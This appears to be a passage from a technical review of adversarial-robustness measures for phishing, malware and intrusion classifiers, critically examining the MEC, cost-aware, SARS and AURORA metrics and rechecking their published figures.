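The study uses a public collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites, with 30 features each. Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on three quarters of the sites: a logistic regression and three tree ensembles (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, another boosting program). From the phishing sites in the remaining quarter that all four classifiers detected, they drew 300 at random and calculated the MEC of each against each classifier. These are the results with all features and the base schedule:

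| Classifier | Accuracy | Median MEC (quartiles) | FRI | $\text{RCI}_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.927 | 2 (1 and 2) | 0.076 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.950 | 2 (2 and 3) | 0.092 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.953 | 2 (2 and 2) | 0.076 | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 0.965 | 2 (2 and 3) | 0.092 | 0.82 |

The median attack effort is 2 for all four classifiers, although their accuracy varies by almost four percentage points. An attacker can evade any of them on a typical page with one full step or two half steps on surface features, which is a day or two of work by the study's estimate. The comparison uses only the pages that all four detect, which could have distorted it, but each classifier's median was also 2 over all the pages it detected.

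Robustness varies more between types of classifier than the medians suggest, although Allagan and colleagues conclude that it is the same for all of them. Most MECs are 1, 2 or 3, so classifiers can differ noticeably and still share a median of 2. At least a quarter of the pages have an MEC of 1 against logistic regression, while at least a quarter have an MEC of 3 or more against the random forest and XGBoost. These two classifiers also have FRIs about a fifth higher than the others, with confidence intervals that barely overlap (0.068 to 0.084 for logistic regression, 0.083 to 0.101 for XGBoost).

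The published accuracy and recall imply that logistic regression also wrongly flags more legitimate sites than the random forest does, about 5% compared with 2%. If an operator set logistic regression to raise no more false alarms than the random forest, phishing pages could look more suspicious and still pass it, so evading it would probably take even less effort. The choice of classifier therefore matters somewhat, though none of the four takes much effort to evade.

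The evasions that take the least effort use few features. With gradient-boosted trees, the three most edited features were the links on the page, the certificate and where the page's forms send data. For logistic regression, 85% of the lowest-effort evasions began with the same feature, compared with 58% for the random forest and a smaller share for the boosted models.

Dropping features can help if it leaves the attacker no easy edits. Allagan and colleagues tested eight features, mostly infrastructure, that still included the certificate. Under the base schedule, the median MEC was again 2, and nearly every evasion began with the certificate. Under the strict schedule, 17 to 19% of pages had no evasion within 18 units against the three tree ensembles. The certificates on these pages already counted as legitimate, so the attacker had no easy improvement left to make. The other pages evaded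 detection with as few units as before. Logistic regression stopped no pages, and with all 30 features no classifier stopped any, even under the strict schedule.

The gain is modest given that the three ensembles lost 5 to 6 percentage points of accuracy compared with the full feature set. It also depends heavily on the ban on adding harmless-looking content. Allagan and colleagues expect the protected share to shrink or vanish if attackers are allowed to add such content.

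An exact search can query the classifier without limit. To represent an attacker with fewer queries, Allagan and colleagues used a greedy search, which settles on one edit at a time, with 50, 100 or 500 queries per page. On the full feature set, the survival rate at a budget of 2 was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the exact search, and the difference shrank as the query limit rose. They don't explain how the greedy search chooses between edits, which matters because their attacker sees only labels, not scores.

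### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues present their main theoretical result as a limit on every classifier. Let $c_{\min}$ be the price of the cheapest edit, and suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the detected phishing pages get past a classifier after a single edit at that price. Then

$$\Pr\big[\text{MEC}(x)\le c_{\min}\big]\ge\alpha,$$

and if $\alpha$ is at least one half, the median MEC is at most $c_{\min}$.

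The MEC is the cost of the cheapest way to evade the classifier. For each of these pages, the single edit is one way to do that, so the MEC can't exceed $c_{\min}$. These pages make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, so if $\alpha \geq 1/2$, the median MEC can't exceed $c_{\min}$ either.

The result holds for any classifier, any data and any price list, because it assumes nothing about them beyond $\alpha$. But the conclusion follows directly from what $\alpha$ measures. A detected page needs at least one edit, and no edit costs less than $c_{\min}$, so $\alpha$ is exactly the share of pages with an MEC of $c_{\min}$.

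Allagan and colleagues also claim that no classifier can exceed this floor unless the developer changes the features or the cost of an edit rises. That doesn't follow, because $\alpha$ depends on the classifier. Detectors A and B in the first example had the same ten features. If each deletion costs 1, one deletion gets every malicious input there past A and none past B, so $\alpha$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. The MECs are 1 and 6, so spreading the weights raised the MEC sixfold without changing the features or the cost of a deletion.

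In the experiments, $\alpha$ was at least one half in only one of the five reported cases, a set of seven surface features, where it was 0.62 and the median was 1. In the other four, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.33 and the median was 2, which is above $c_{\min}$. The theorem does not bound the median in these cases. The finding that four common classifiers all take little effort to evade is empirical and would be just as interesting without the theorem.

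### Does the price list decide the result?

Allagan and colleagues changed the effort values assigned to edits to see whether the results held, testing mostly with the gradient-boosted trees. Halving or doubling the values for semi-domain or infrastructure edits left the median at 2, because the lowest-effort evasions rarely used them. Moving the certificate from the surface group to the semi-domain group also left the median at 2 when all 30 features were used, since attackers had other low-effort edits. The same move raised the median to 3 with the eight-feature set, in which nearly every evasion starts with the certificate.

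Raising surface prices had a much larger effect:

| Surface prices multiplied by | Median MEC | $\text{RCI}_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.82 |

A median of 2 therefore means little outside this set of costs. The last row also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the results. At four times the original price, a surface edit costs as much as an infrastructure edit and more than a semi-domain edit, yet the same three features still receive most of the edits, so low cost can't be the reason. More likely, the classifier gives these features so much influence that changing others rarely alters the label. The model's reliance on a few features seems to matter at least as much here as the economics of features, although Allagan and colleagues argue that the economics matters more than the model.

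All of these tests assume that the effort of changing several features is the sum of the effort for each one. If an attacker has to wait for both domain age and traffic, the two waits can run at the same time, but the sum counts both in full. An attacker can also use one aged domain for many pages, which spreads the effort of getting it across all of them. Someone who breaks into an established website gets its age, traffic and DNS record all at once, so the infrastructure features that look safest in the table may be the easiest for that attacker to fake.

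The half steps are a separate problem because some lead to values that never occur in the data. Allagan and colleagues describe all 30 features as having three values, but in the dataset, described in *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016), at least 21 have only two. One of these is domain age, which the search may move from −1 to 0 for 4 units, although no page in the data has a value of 0. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a page that nobody could build, with a value of 0.5 for a feature that records whether or not the page uses a certain email function. Some of the MECs may therefore be too low, though the links and the certificate, two of the three most edited features, do have three values.

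The data are also old, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the collection, lists a 2012 paper as the collection's introductory paper. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the features leave out signals that newer detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to a well-known brand and the behaviour of its scripts, and that others need to repeat the measurements on current data. Newer data isn't necessarily better. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a large new collection of phishing pages, reports that existing datasets have leakage (overlap between training and test data) and unrealistic proportions of phishing. LNU-Phish, which contains phishing sites from March and April 2019, would at least allow a direct comparison, because its features follow the same guidelines as those of the older collection.

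### When is an evasion worth its cost?

A low MEC doesn't mean that anyone will bother. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, add what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful adversarial sample $x'$ brings in $g(x')$, its utility is

$$u(x')=g(x')-C(x\to x'),$$

and the attacker uses it only if the utility reaches a chosen profit margin $\tau$. In their main experiments, the gain doesn't depend on the changes, so an input is worth attacking exactly when

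$$\text{MEC}(x)\le g(x)-\tau.$$

One of their three datasets contains about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. They price a change of device type at \$0.10, a new email domain at \$0.20 and a different type of payment card at \$20, roughly what a stolen card cost on darknet markets at the time. The attacker gains the amount of the payment. Suppose two fraudulent payments, one of \$15 and one of \$2,000, each need a different card to get through. Both have an MEC of \$20, so a median MEC gives them equal weight, even though the attacker would lose \$5 on the first and earn \$1,980 on the second.

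The dollar cost of a change is also not always proportional to its size. For a dataset of loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assume that an applicant can pay someone with a perfect credit score of 1 to share their credit, which moves the applicant's own score halfway to 1. At an assumed \$10,000 each time, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

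The attack repeatedly makes the change that most improves the classifier's score per dollar. This is faster than uniform-cost search but doesn't always find the cheapest evasion. The typical sample cost the minimum, the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few samples cost over 100 times the minimum. Against undefended classifiers on the payment data, successful attacks made an average profit of about \$10 to \$125, depending on the classifier.

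Kireev and colleagues also compared two kinds of adversarial training. One protects every input against the same attack budget. The other sets each input's budget at $g(x)-\tau$, so that valuable inputs get more protection, and it gave better robustness against profit-seeking attackers at the same accuracy. On the loan data, attackers made more profit per successful attack against one classifier trained with a uniform budget than against the undefended one.

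The last result can be misleading because Kireev and colleagues average profit over successful attacks only. If nine frauds earn \$50 each and a tenth earns \$1,000, the average is \$145. A defence that stops the nine small ones raises the average to \$1,000, even though the attacker's total falls from \$1,450 to \$1,000. Dividing total profit by the number of inputs attacked would show the improvement, because that average falls from \$145 to \$100.

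They sensibly require a defence to beat a classifier that simply ignores every feature the attacker can change. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, ignoring those features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no room for a better defence. Accuracy fell further on the payment data, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the loan data, from 68.0% to 55.6%, so there is more reason to keep the features and defend them there. A similar comparison would have been useful in the phishing study, where the most cautious feature set still contained the certificate.

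All of this depends on knowing the attacker's prices and gains, which Kireev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They point out that a lower bound on costs is enough, since a classifier that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. By the same reasoning, a defender needs an upper bound on gains. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that prices set by hand for one application don't carry over to another. They instead measure the number and size of the changes, with sizes scaled to each feature. This measure can be used across applications, but it isn't in dollars, so it can't be compared with a gain. The phishing study's units can't be either. Its median of 2 shows that evasion is easy compared with building up a domain's reputation, but not whether a phisher would earn enough from a page to make the edits worthwhile.

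## How does SARS combine the measures, and does its experiment support it?

Distance, feature ratio and success rate can each rank the same classifiers differently. A composite score combines several such measures into one number, giving a single ranking. Lee and colleagues built SARS, the Sophisticated Adversarial Robustness Score, by multiplying some measures and dividing by others. They wanted a score that works for any classifier and rises whenever adversarial samples become harder to produce.

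### The formula, term by term

For each original input $X$ with features $x_i$ and its adversarial sample $X'$ with features $x'_i$, they calculate a weighted distance $d$. They then average it and divide by the success rate:

$$d(X,X')=\frac{R\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\dfrac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{r_i}}}{\Delta P},\qquad \text{SARS}=\frac{\text{mean of } d(X,X')}{S}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $R$ is the feature ratio, $r_i$ is the width of the range of feature $i$ (10 for a feature that runs from −5 to 5), $\Delta P$ is the change in the classifier's predicted probability, and $S$ is the attack success rate.

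Lee and colleagues give a reason for each part of the score. The square root measures perturbation size, and an attack that requires a larger perturbation is harder. Dividing by $r_i$ is meant to stop features with large values from dominating. The ratio $R$ is in the numerator because they treat a high feature ratio as a sign of robustness. $\Delta P$ is in the denominator because a classifier whose output changes greatly after a small perturbation is easy to attack. The score includes $S$ because fewer successes mean a harder attack.

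SARS combines the measures because any single one depends on the attack's settings. For example, a larger perturbation limit raises both the success rate and the distance, and dividing one by the other partly cancels these effects.

To see the formula at work, take a malware detector with 100 features, each between 0 and 1. An attacker adds 0.02 to 25 of them, and the predicted probability of malware falls from 0.95 to 0.45. The distance is $\sqrt{25\times0.02^2}=0.1$, the feature ratio is 0.25 and $\Delta P$ is 0.5, so

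$$d=\frac{0.25\times0.1}{0.5}=0.05.$$

If every successful attack gives the same value and 80% of attacks succeed, SARS is $0.05/0.8=0.0625$. (Lee and colleagues don't say whether failed attempts count in the mean. The examples below leave them out.)

Doubling the size of each change doubles the SARS score. Doubling the number of changed features, with each change the same size, multiplies the score by about 2.8, because the number of changes appears in both the ratio and, under the square root, the distance. SARS therefore gives the number of changes more weight than is obvious from the formula.

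### Can SARS compare different classifiers?

Lee and colleagues say that the ranges $r_i$ and the feature ratio make it possible to compare models with different inputs. The printed formula doesn't make this possible, because it divides the squared difference by the range when it should divide by the square of the range.

Suppose one feature is a file's size, from 0 to 10 megabytes, and the attacker adds 1 megabyte. This contributes $1^2/10=0.1$ to the sum, so if nothing else changes, the distance is 0.32. In kilobytes, the change is 1,000 and the range is 10,000, so the feature contributes $1000^2/10000=100$ and the distance is 10. The same attack therefore gets a score 32 times as high. With $r_i^2$ in the formula, the distance would be 0.1 in both cases. The missing square may just be a misprint. It doesn't affect the published scores, because the preprocessing in the experiment scales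 every feature to between 0 and 1, but anyone who applies the formula to unscaled data needs to correct it.

The number of features distorts the score even with the square restored. If the developer of the 100-feature detector feeds every feature in twice and the attacker changes both copies, the ratio stays at 25% but the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The score goes up by 41%, although the attacker's job is the same. Dividing the distance by $\sqrt n$ would fix this. But adding features that the classifier ignores lowers the score, because it lowers the feature ratio, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ would lower the score further. So two detectors that are equally hard to evade can have quite different scores just because their developers set up the inputs differently.

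SARS also depends on the perturbation limit the evaluator sets. Once every attack succeeds, $S$ can't rise any further, but an attack that always uses the full limit produces larger distances as the limit rises. $\Delta P$ can't exceed 1, so it can't keep offsetting this increase. A classifier that fails every time can therefore get an arbitrarily high SARS if the evaluator sets the limit too high, at least until the changes reach the ends of the features' ranges.

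### Dividing by the change in probability

$\Delta P$ is the weakest part of the score, because it tends to reward a classifier for being unsure.

Suppose two detectors both let a file through after the same change to the same features. The first had given the original file a 99% probability of being malware and the second had given it 55%. Both give the altered file 49%. $\Delta P$ is 0.50 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the formula rates the second detector as more than eight times as robust, even though it had barely detected the original file.

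A developer can also raise the score without changing any decisions. Many networks turn a raw output $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If an attack moves $z$ from 3 to −1, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.27, a change of 0.68. Dividing all raw outputs by 10 leaves every label and adversarial sample unchanged, but the probability now falls only from 0.57 to 0.48, a change of 0.10 before rounding the two probabilities, and SARS is almost seven times as high. Guo and colleagues' hypervolume has the opposite fault, since it rises when a developer makes the probabilities more extreme.

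Small values of $\Delta P$ can also dominate the average. If nine samples have a $d$ of 0.05 and a tenth is the same except for a $\Delta P$ of 0.005, the tenth has a $d$ of 5 and the mean rises from 0.05 to 0.545. SARS reintroduces such outliers, which ARS excludes.

### Multiplication and its alternatives

Multiplying the measures has an advantage over adding them. To add a distance to a success rate, an evaluator must first decide how much distance one percentage point is worth. In a product, changing the scale of one measure multiplies every classifier's score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same.

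SARS still trades success rate against distance, at a fixed rate that is easy to overlook. Halving the success rate has exactly the same effect on the score as doubling the distance. Suppose every attack on one detector succeeds at a distance of 0.4, and a quarter of the attacks on another succeed at a distance of 0.1. If the other terms are equal, the two detectors get the same score. An operator who can spot any change larger than 0.3 by other means should prefer the first detector, while one with no such check will probably want the second.

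Other composite scores make different choices. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, the thesis that introduces AURORA, reviews 146 articles on measuring robustness and describes several. One of them, Comprehensive Adversarial Robustness (CAR), is also a product of ratios. With $C$ for accuracy on unaltered data, $A$ for adversarial accuracy and $D$ for the average perturbation strength,

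$$\text{CAR}=\frac{D}{C-A}\,(1+C).$$

The factor $1+C$ looks like a bonus for accuracy. But since $A=C(1-S)$, the difference $C-A$ equals $C\times S$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{D}{S}\Big(1+\frac1C\Big),$$

which falls as accuracy rises. If attacks of the same strength succeed 40% of the time against two classifiers, one with 95% accuracy and the other with 60%, CAR is $5.1D$ for the first and $6.7D$ for the second. With several parts in a product, it is easy to lose track of what the whole thing favours.

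The Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS) is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, $2CA/(C+A)$. It lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 if either accuracy is. For the two classifiers in the first section with 57% adversarial accuracy, HRS is 0.71 for the one that started at 95% and 0.58 for the one that started at 60%. This ranks their overall usefulness sensibly, though the first loses far more of its correct answers under attack. A harmonic mean only makes sense for quantities on the same scale, so HRS cannot include a distance.

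### The malware experiment

Lee and colleagues tested SARS on Windows programs from a 2019 data challenge run by KISA, South Korea's internet security agency. The training set had 17,562 malicious and 11,568 normal files. They described each file by 1,764 features that a program can read off without running the file. Jeong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Effective Adversarial Attack Creation for Robustness Improvement*, a paper from the same university department on the same data, give the full breakdown:

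| Source of the features | Number |
|---|---|
| File header | 37 |
| Libraries that the program loads | 512 |
| System functions that it calls | 512 |
| Entropy (a measure of randomness) of the file's sections | 128 |
| Text strings | 525 |
| Bytes at the point where execution starts | 50 |

Lee and colleagues scaled the features to between 0 and 1, arranged them in a 42 by 42 square and trained a convolutional network, a type usually used for images. Its recall and accuracy were both 0.9767, which suggests that the recall is an average over both classes, weighted by their size. That average always equals the accuracy, so 0.9767 is probably not the share of malware that the network caught.

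They then attacked the five most common malware families, 1,653 training files in all. The attack was PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 0.01, steps of 0.00001, up to 10,000 iterations and five random starting points. They attacked each file three times, which makes 4,959 attempts. For each family, they compared the two scores with the drop in recall:

| Family | Files | Recall change | ARS | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
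| autoit | 517 | 0.7911 | 0.223638 | 0.000199 |
| ramnit | 369 | 0.9593 | 0.217001 | 0.000102 |
| scar | 281 | 0.3488 | 0.229269 | 0.000219 |
| winactivator | 288 | 0.7488 | 0.260872 | 0.000165 |
| zegost | 198 | 0.8578 | 0.218290 | 0.000134 |

Lee and colleagues reason that a family that loses more recall is easier to attack, so the better score is the one that follows the recall change more closely. Both scores rank ramnit last, which matches the recall change. SARS also matches it by ranking scar first, whereas ARS ranks winactivator first. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude that SARS measures robustness more accurately.

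Part of their case rests on a graph in which they rescale each score to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, scar's ARS is only 0.28, which they describe as very low. But it is the second-highest ARS of the five, and it looks low because winactivator's is so far above the rest.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

Lee and colleagues report no correlations, but they can be calculated from their table. The linear correlation with the change in recall is −0.83 for SARS and −0.24 for ARS. A perfect score would have −1, since robustness should fall as the loss of recall rises. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the families, is −0.9 for both. SARS swaps only the neighbours autoit and winactivator, and ARS swaps only winactivator and scar. The stronger linear correlation of SARS therefore comes entirely from the spacing between five values.

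Even that advantage is mostly built in. The network detected nearly all of these files before the attack, so the recall change is practically the attack success rate, and SARS divides by the attack success rate. Multiplying each family's SARS by its recall change removes that term and shows what the distance, the feature ratio and the change in probability contribute:

| Family | SARS, in millionths | SARS without the success rate, in millionths |
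|---|---|---|
| scar | 219 | 76 |
| autoit | 199 | 157 |
| winactivator | 165 | 124 |
| zegost | 134 | 115 |
| ramnit | 102 | 98 |

Without the success rate, scar drops from the most robust family to the least robust. The linear correlation with the recall change goes from −0.83 to +0.48, which has the wrong sign, and the rank correlation is close to zero. The other terms therefore make SARS agree less well with the recall change, the measure Lee and colleagues chose for comparison. The success rate alone would have agreed with it perfectly, but that agreement would have been meaningless.

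The other terms may still measure something real that the success rate misses, which was the reason for including them. A comparison with the success rate can't show this, because any information they add counts as an error.

The comparison also seems to have used a weaker ARS than the original. Lee and colleagues repeat the original rule that ARS is infinite when fewer than half of the attacks succeed. Only 294 of the 843 attempts on scar files (35%) succeeded, yet their table lists an ARS of 0.229 for scar. They could have counted a file as a success if any of its three attempts worked. That would require at least one success on 141 of the 281 files, and 294 successes could cover that many files only if the outcome often varied between attempts on the same file.

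*A Study on Robustness Evaluation and Improvement of AI Model* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, offers a simpler explanation. It defines ARS as the mean distance over successful samples only. If the group also left out failures in 2023, it removed the one feature of ARS that reflects the success rate. SARS has that feature, which would explain why it followed the success rate better.

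With the original rule, scar would have an infinite ARS and rank as the most robust family. If the other four families kept their order, ARS would rank all five in the same order as the recall change does, while the SARS ranking differs from that order by one swap.

### Do the published numbers fit together?

PGD could move a file by at most 0.01 in $L_2$, but the ARS values are all above 0.21, more than 20 times the limit. Lee and colleagues describe ARS as using Euclidean distance, which is $L_2$, but Hartl and colleagues used $L_1$. Values around 0.22 would fit the limit if they were measured in $L_1$, because a perturbation of 0.01 in $L_2$ spread evenly over 1,764 features has an $L_1$ distance of $0.01\times\sqrt{1764}=0.42$.

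However, the SARS values then become impossible. For an attack to reach an $L_1$ distance of 0.217, the figure for ramnit, with an $L_2$ distance of no more than 0.01, it has to change at least $(0.217/0.01)^2\approx471$ features. That is a feature ratio of 27%. Since $\Delta P$ can't exceed 1, the formula gives ramnit a SARS of at least

$$\frac{0.27\times0.01}{0.959}\approx0.0028,$$

about 27 times the published value.

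If the ARS values are instead Euclidean and the stated limit is wrong, some of the published SARS values are too low to be possible. Every adversarial sample changes at least one of the 1,764 features, so the lowest possible SARS for ramnit is $0.217/1764/0.959=0.000128$, but the published value is 0.000102. The published values for scar, winactivator and zegost are also below their own minimums, calculated in the same way. The value for autoit is possible only if the attack changed barely more than one feature per file.

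Whichever distance Lee and colleagues used, the published scores can't all follow from the published formula and settings. They may have applied further scaling that the paper leaves out. The ranking and correlations would still hold if that scaling multiplied every family's score by the same constant, but they might not if it affected the families differently. The paper doesn't give the feature ratios or probability changes needed to check.

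### Retraining on ramnit

Because ramnit had the lowest SARS, Lee and colleagues tried to strengthen the network against it. Their 1,107 attempts on ramnit files had produced 1,062 adversarial samples. They labelled these as malware, added them to the training set, retrained the network and repeated the attack on the same files. This time 664 attempts succeeded. SARS rose from 0.000102 to 0.000174, while ARS hardly changed.

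The paper reports a new success rate of 62.3%, but 664 out of 1,107 is 60.0%. It also reports that the "recall reduction rate" improved by 64.96%. That figure is the new success rate divided by the old one (62.3 / 95.9), so the improvement is 35% by the paper's own numbers and 37% with the corrected rate.

SARS rose by a factor of 1.71. Because SARS divides by the success rate, the fall in successes from 1,062 to 664 accounts for a factor of 1.60. The distance, the feature ratio and the change in probability together account for the remaining increase of about 7%. Lee and colleagues take the small change in ARS as a sign that SARS is the more complete measure, but a reader would have learned nearly as much from the two success rates alone.

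The drop in successes is large enough to take seriously, but it is less clear whether it would hold for new files, because the attack used the same 369 files that had supplied the extra training samples. The test set contained 57 other ramnit files, and attacking those would have shown whether the network had learned something general about the family.

They also didn't attack the other four families again, even though retraining that helps one family can evidently leave another worse off. This happened in the 2022 study, where Lee and colleagues trained a different network on 165 features and used the Carlini and Wagner attack on 40 files from each of the same five families. After they retrained the network on the adversarial samples from all five, the attack succeeded on 140 of the 200 files, up from 124. For scar, successes rose from 15 to 32, and the mean distance of the successful samples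 fell from 4.44 to 0.91. For ramnit, successes barely changed, but the mean distance tripled from 0.75 to 2.37. Lee and colleagues suspected that the attack had missed closer adversarial samples in directions it hadn't searched, and they recommended attacking each file several times. The 2023 experiment did this, with three attempts per file.

Oddly, the retrained network's accuracy, precision, recall and F1-score are identical to the original network's to four decimals. An accuracy of 0.9767 on 9,031 test files means exactly 8,821 correct answers, so if both figures are right, the two networks classified the same number of files correctly. That could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the earlier table by mistake. Until this is settled, it is hard to tell how much the retraining reduced ordinary accuracy, if at all.

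### What would a fair test look like?

The experiment supports some of what Lee and colleagues set out to show. A network that detected almost every file in these families lost between 35 and 96 percentage points of recall under attack, so its ordinary scores did not reveal how vulnerable it was. The families differ a great deal in how easily PGD can disguise them, and breaking robustness down by family is a good way to decide where to add training data. SARS identified the family that was easiest to attack, but so did ARS, and so did the success rate, which is much easier to calculate. The experiment does not support the claim that SARS is more accurate than ARS.

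To support SARS, the experiment would need to compare it with a measure that isn't already in its formula, such as how easily a second attack succeeds on the same network. If SARS measured with PGD predicted which families were most vulnerable to the second attack better than PGD's own success rate did, that would justify the extra terms.

Jeong and colleagues came close to running this test. Their network has the same design and accuracy, and they attacked the same 1,653 files with PGD at the same settings and with their own method. Their method estimates how much each feature contributes to the network's decision, then sets the three most influential features in each column of the 42-by-42 square, 126 in all, to the lowest values found in normal files. PGD succeeded on 1,249 files and took an average of 20 minutes per adversarial sample, while their method succeeded on 1,044 and took 0.35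 seconds. They report only these totals, but a breakdown by family would be enough to compare SARS, ARS and the plain success rate as predictors.

In their timings, PGD takes 20 minutes to produce each adversarial sample, or three an hour, while the faster method produces about 10,000 an hour. Lee and colleagues left time out of SARS because equipment differs, but no plausible difference in equipment explains a factor of more than 3,000. An operator who judged this network by a SARS calculated with PGD would not know that an attacker could disguise most of the files almost instantly.

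Web searches turn up no replication of the experiment and no later use of SARS by another group, though a citation index might list some. The acronym list in Silva's thesis includes ARS but not SARS. This omission is weak evidence of how the score was received, because Silva searched only the IEEE, Elsevier and ACM databases, and Lee and colleagues published with Tech Science Press.

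## How should a score treat impossible inputs and several attacks at once?

A network monitor may store each connection's protocol in one-hot columns, with a 1 in either the TCP or the UDP column and a 0 in the other. An attack designed for images treats these columns like pixels, so it might set TCP to 0.7 and UDP to −3. If the label changes, the evaluator records a success, although no real connection could produce those numbers. An evaluator who runs several attacks also has to decide how to score the classifier when one attack succeeds on 89% of inputs and another on none.

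AURORA, the tool from Silva's thesis, addresses both problems for tabular data. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present a revised version in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. The revised version runs up to five attacks, discounts the successes of attacks that move too far from the original inputs, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100.

### What goes into the score

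The score is

$$\text{robustness}=100-\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{adj}}+\text{MR}_{\text{adj}}+\text{AD}}{3},$$

with all three terms in percent. $\text{ASR}$ is the success rate of targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular label. $\text{MR}$, the misclassification rate, is the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the new label is wrong. $\text{AD}$, attack deterioration, is the relative loss of accuracy, or $(C-A)/C$, where $C$ is the accuracy before the attack and $A$ the accuracy after it. The subscript marks the two terms that AURORA discounts for implausible samples.

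Silva and colleagues call a classifier "not robust" if it scores up to 20, "weakly robust" up to 40, "moderately robust" up to 60, "robust" up to 80 and "very robust" above that. They calculate a standard score, which averages each term over all the attacks, and a worst-case score, which takes the highest value of each term.

Adding the terms works better here than it would in SARS because all three are percentages, but two of them measure almost the same thing. The relative accuracy loss equals the attack success rate defined in the first section, apart from the occasional wrong answer that an attack corrects. The misclassification rate is nearly the same number if the classifier was right about nearly everything before the attack, and Silva notes in the thesis that the two are identical when clean accuracy is 100%. So the score counts the same damage twice, once with a reduction for implausible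 samples and once without.

### The plausibility discount

AURORA measures the distance between an original and its adversarial sample in two parts. For numerical features it uses the Euclidean distance after scaling, and for categories it counts the columns that differ, so changing a category adds 2. The tool then compares the distance with a threshold,

$$T=2K+\sum_j|\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $K$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ stands for the values of numerical feature $j$ in the unaltered data. An attack may therefore change every category once, and shift the numerical features by about their typical size, without any discount.

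If the distance exceeds the threshold, AURORA adds a penalty of $K\times T/10$ for each fault in the categories, such as a value other than 0 or 1, two active options or none. With $x$ for the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$, the share of the success rate that still counts is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x=0\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{0.9\,x}{T} & 0<x\le T\\[6pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x-T/2)} & x>T.\end{cases}$$

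| Distance from the original | Excess $x$ | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $T$ | 0 | 100% |
| $1.5\,T$ | $0.5\,T$ | 55% |
| $2\,T$ | $T$ | 10% |
| $3\,T$ | $2\,T$ | 3.3% |
| $11\,T$ | $10\,T$ | 0.5% |

The thesis describes the share as levelling off near 10%, but the formula tends to zero, and the published results follow the formula.

One attack in the 2026 test, HopSkipJump, produced samples at a distance of 147.22 against a threshold of 4.03. The excess is 143.19, so

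$$f=\frac{4.03}{20\times(143.19-2.015)}\approx0.0014,$$

and a misclassification rate of 81.8% shrinks to 0.12%. The samples deserved it. Some had values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

But the discount misses some impossible inputs. If an attack sets a TCP connection's UDP column to 1 and leaves the TCP column alone, the connection has two protocols at once. Only one column has changed, so the distance is 1. Even if AURORA added the penalty, which was 0.81 in this test, the total would be 1.81, well below 4.03, so the connection would count in full.

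The tool also applies a single factor to each attack. According to the thesis, it takes the median distance for each feature over the successful samples and adds up the medians. Suppose an attack changes the label of 1,000 connections, 490 of them by plausible changes and 510 by pushing the same feature to an absurd value. The median for that feature is absurd, so the adjusted rate is close to zero, although the attacker has 490 usable samples. If 510 changes were plausible and 490 absurd, all 1,000 would count in full.

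### The intrusion-detection test

Silva and colleagues tried the tool on a CatBoost classifier, an ensemble of boosted trees. They trained the classifier on GeNIS, a dataset of network traffic with benign connections and three types of attack, using only four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets from the source, the protocol and the connection state. Accuracy was 99.74% on the full test set and 99.3% on the 1,000 randomly chosen connections used for the evaluation. The targeted attacks were meant to make the classifier mistake the 737 connections labelled as attacks for benign ones.

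Four of the five attacks could run on this classifier:

- The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered input that already has a wrong label and moves it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.
- HopSkipJump does much the same, but uses the classifier's answers to estimate the best direction.
- Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) makes small changes and estimates a gradient from the classifier's confidence.
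- The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), designed for tabular data, changes features only within patterns that the user sets, and stops at the first success.

The fifth, the Carlini and Wagner attack, needs real gradients, which CatBoost doesn't provide. Silva and colleagues ran the first three attacks in their original form and in a constrained form, which repairs each finished sample by keeping only the highest option in each category and rounding features that must be whole numbers.

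In the table below, an arrow shows the effect of the discount:

| Attack | Labels changed, untargeted | Attacks passed as benign, targeted | Accuracy loss, untargeted and targeted | Time, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 84.5% | 88.6% and 72.0% | 0.17 s |
| Boundary, constrained | 9.4% → 10.2% | 12.2% | 9.3% and 10.8% | 422 s |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 48.3% | 42.3% and 40.8% | 196 s |
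| ZOO, constrained | 0% | none | 0% and 0% | 2 s |
| Boundary, original | 68.8% → 0.10% | 100% → 0.14% | 68.6% and 73.5% | 420 s |
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% → 0.12% | 100% → 0.14% | 81.1% and 73.5% | 193 s |
| ZOO, original | 0% | none | 0% and 0% | 2 s |

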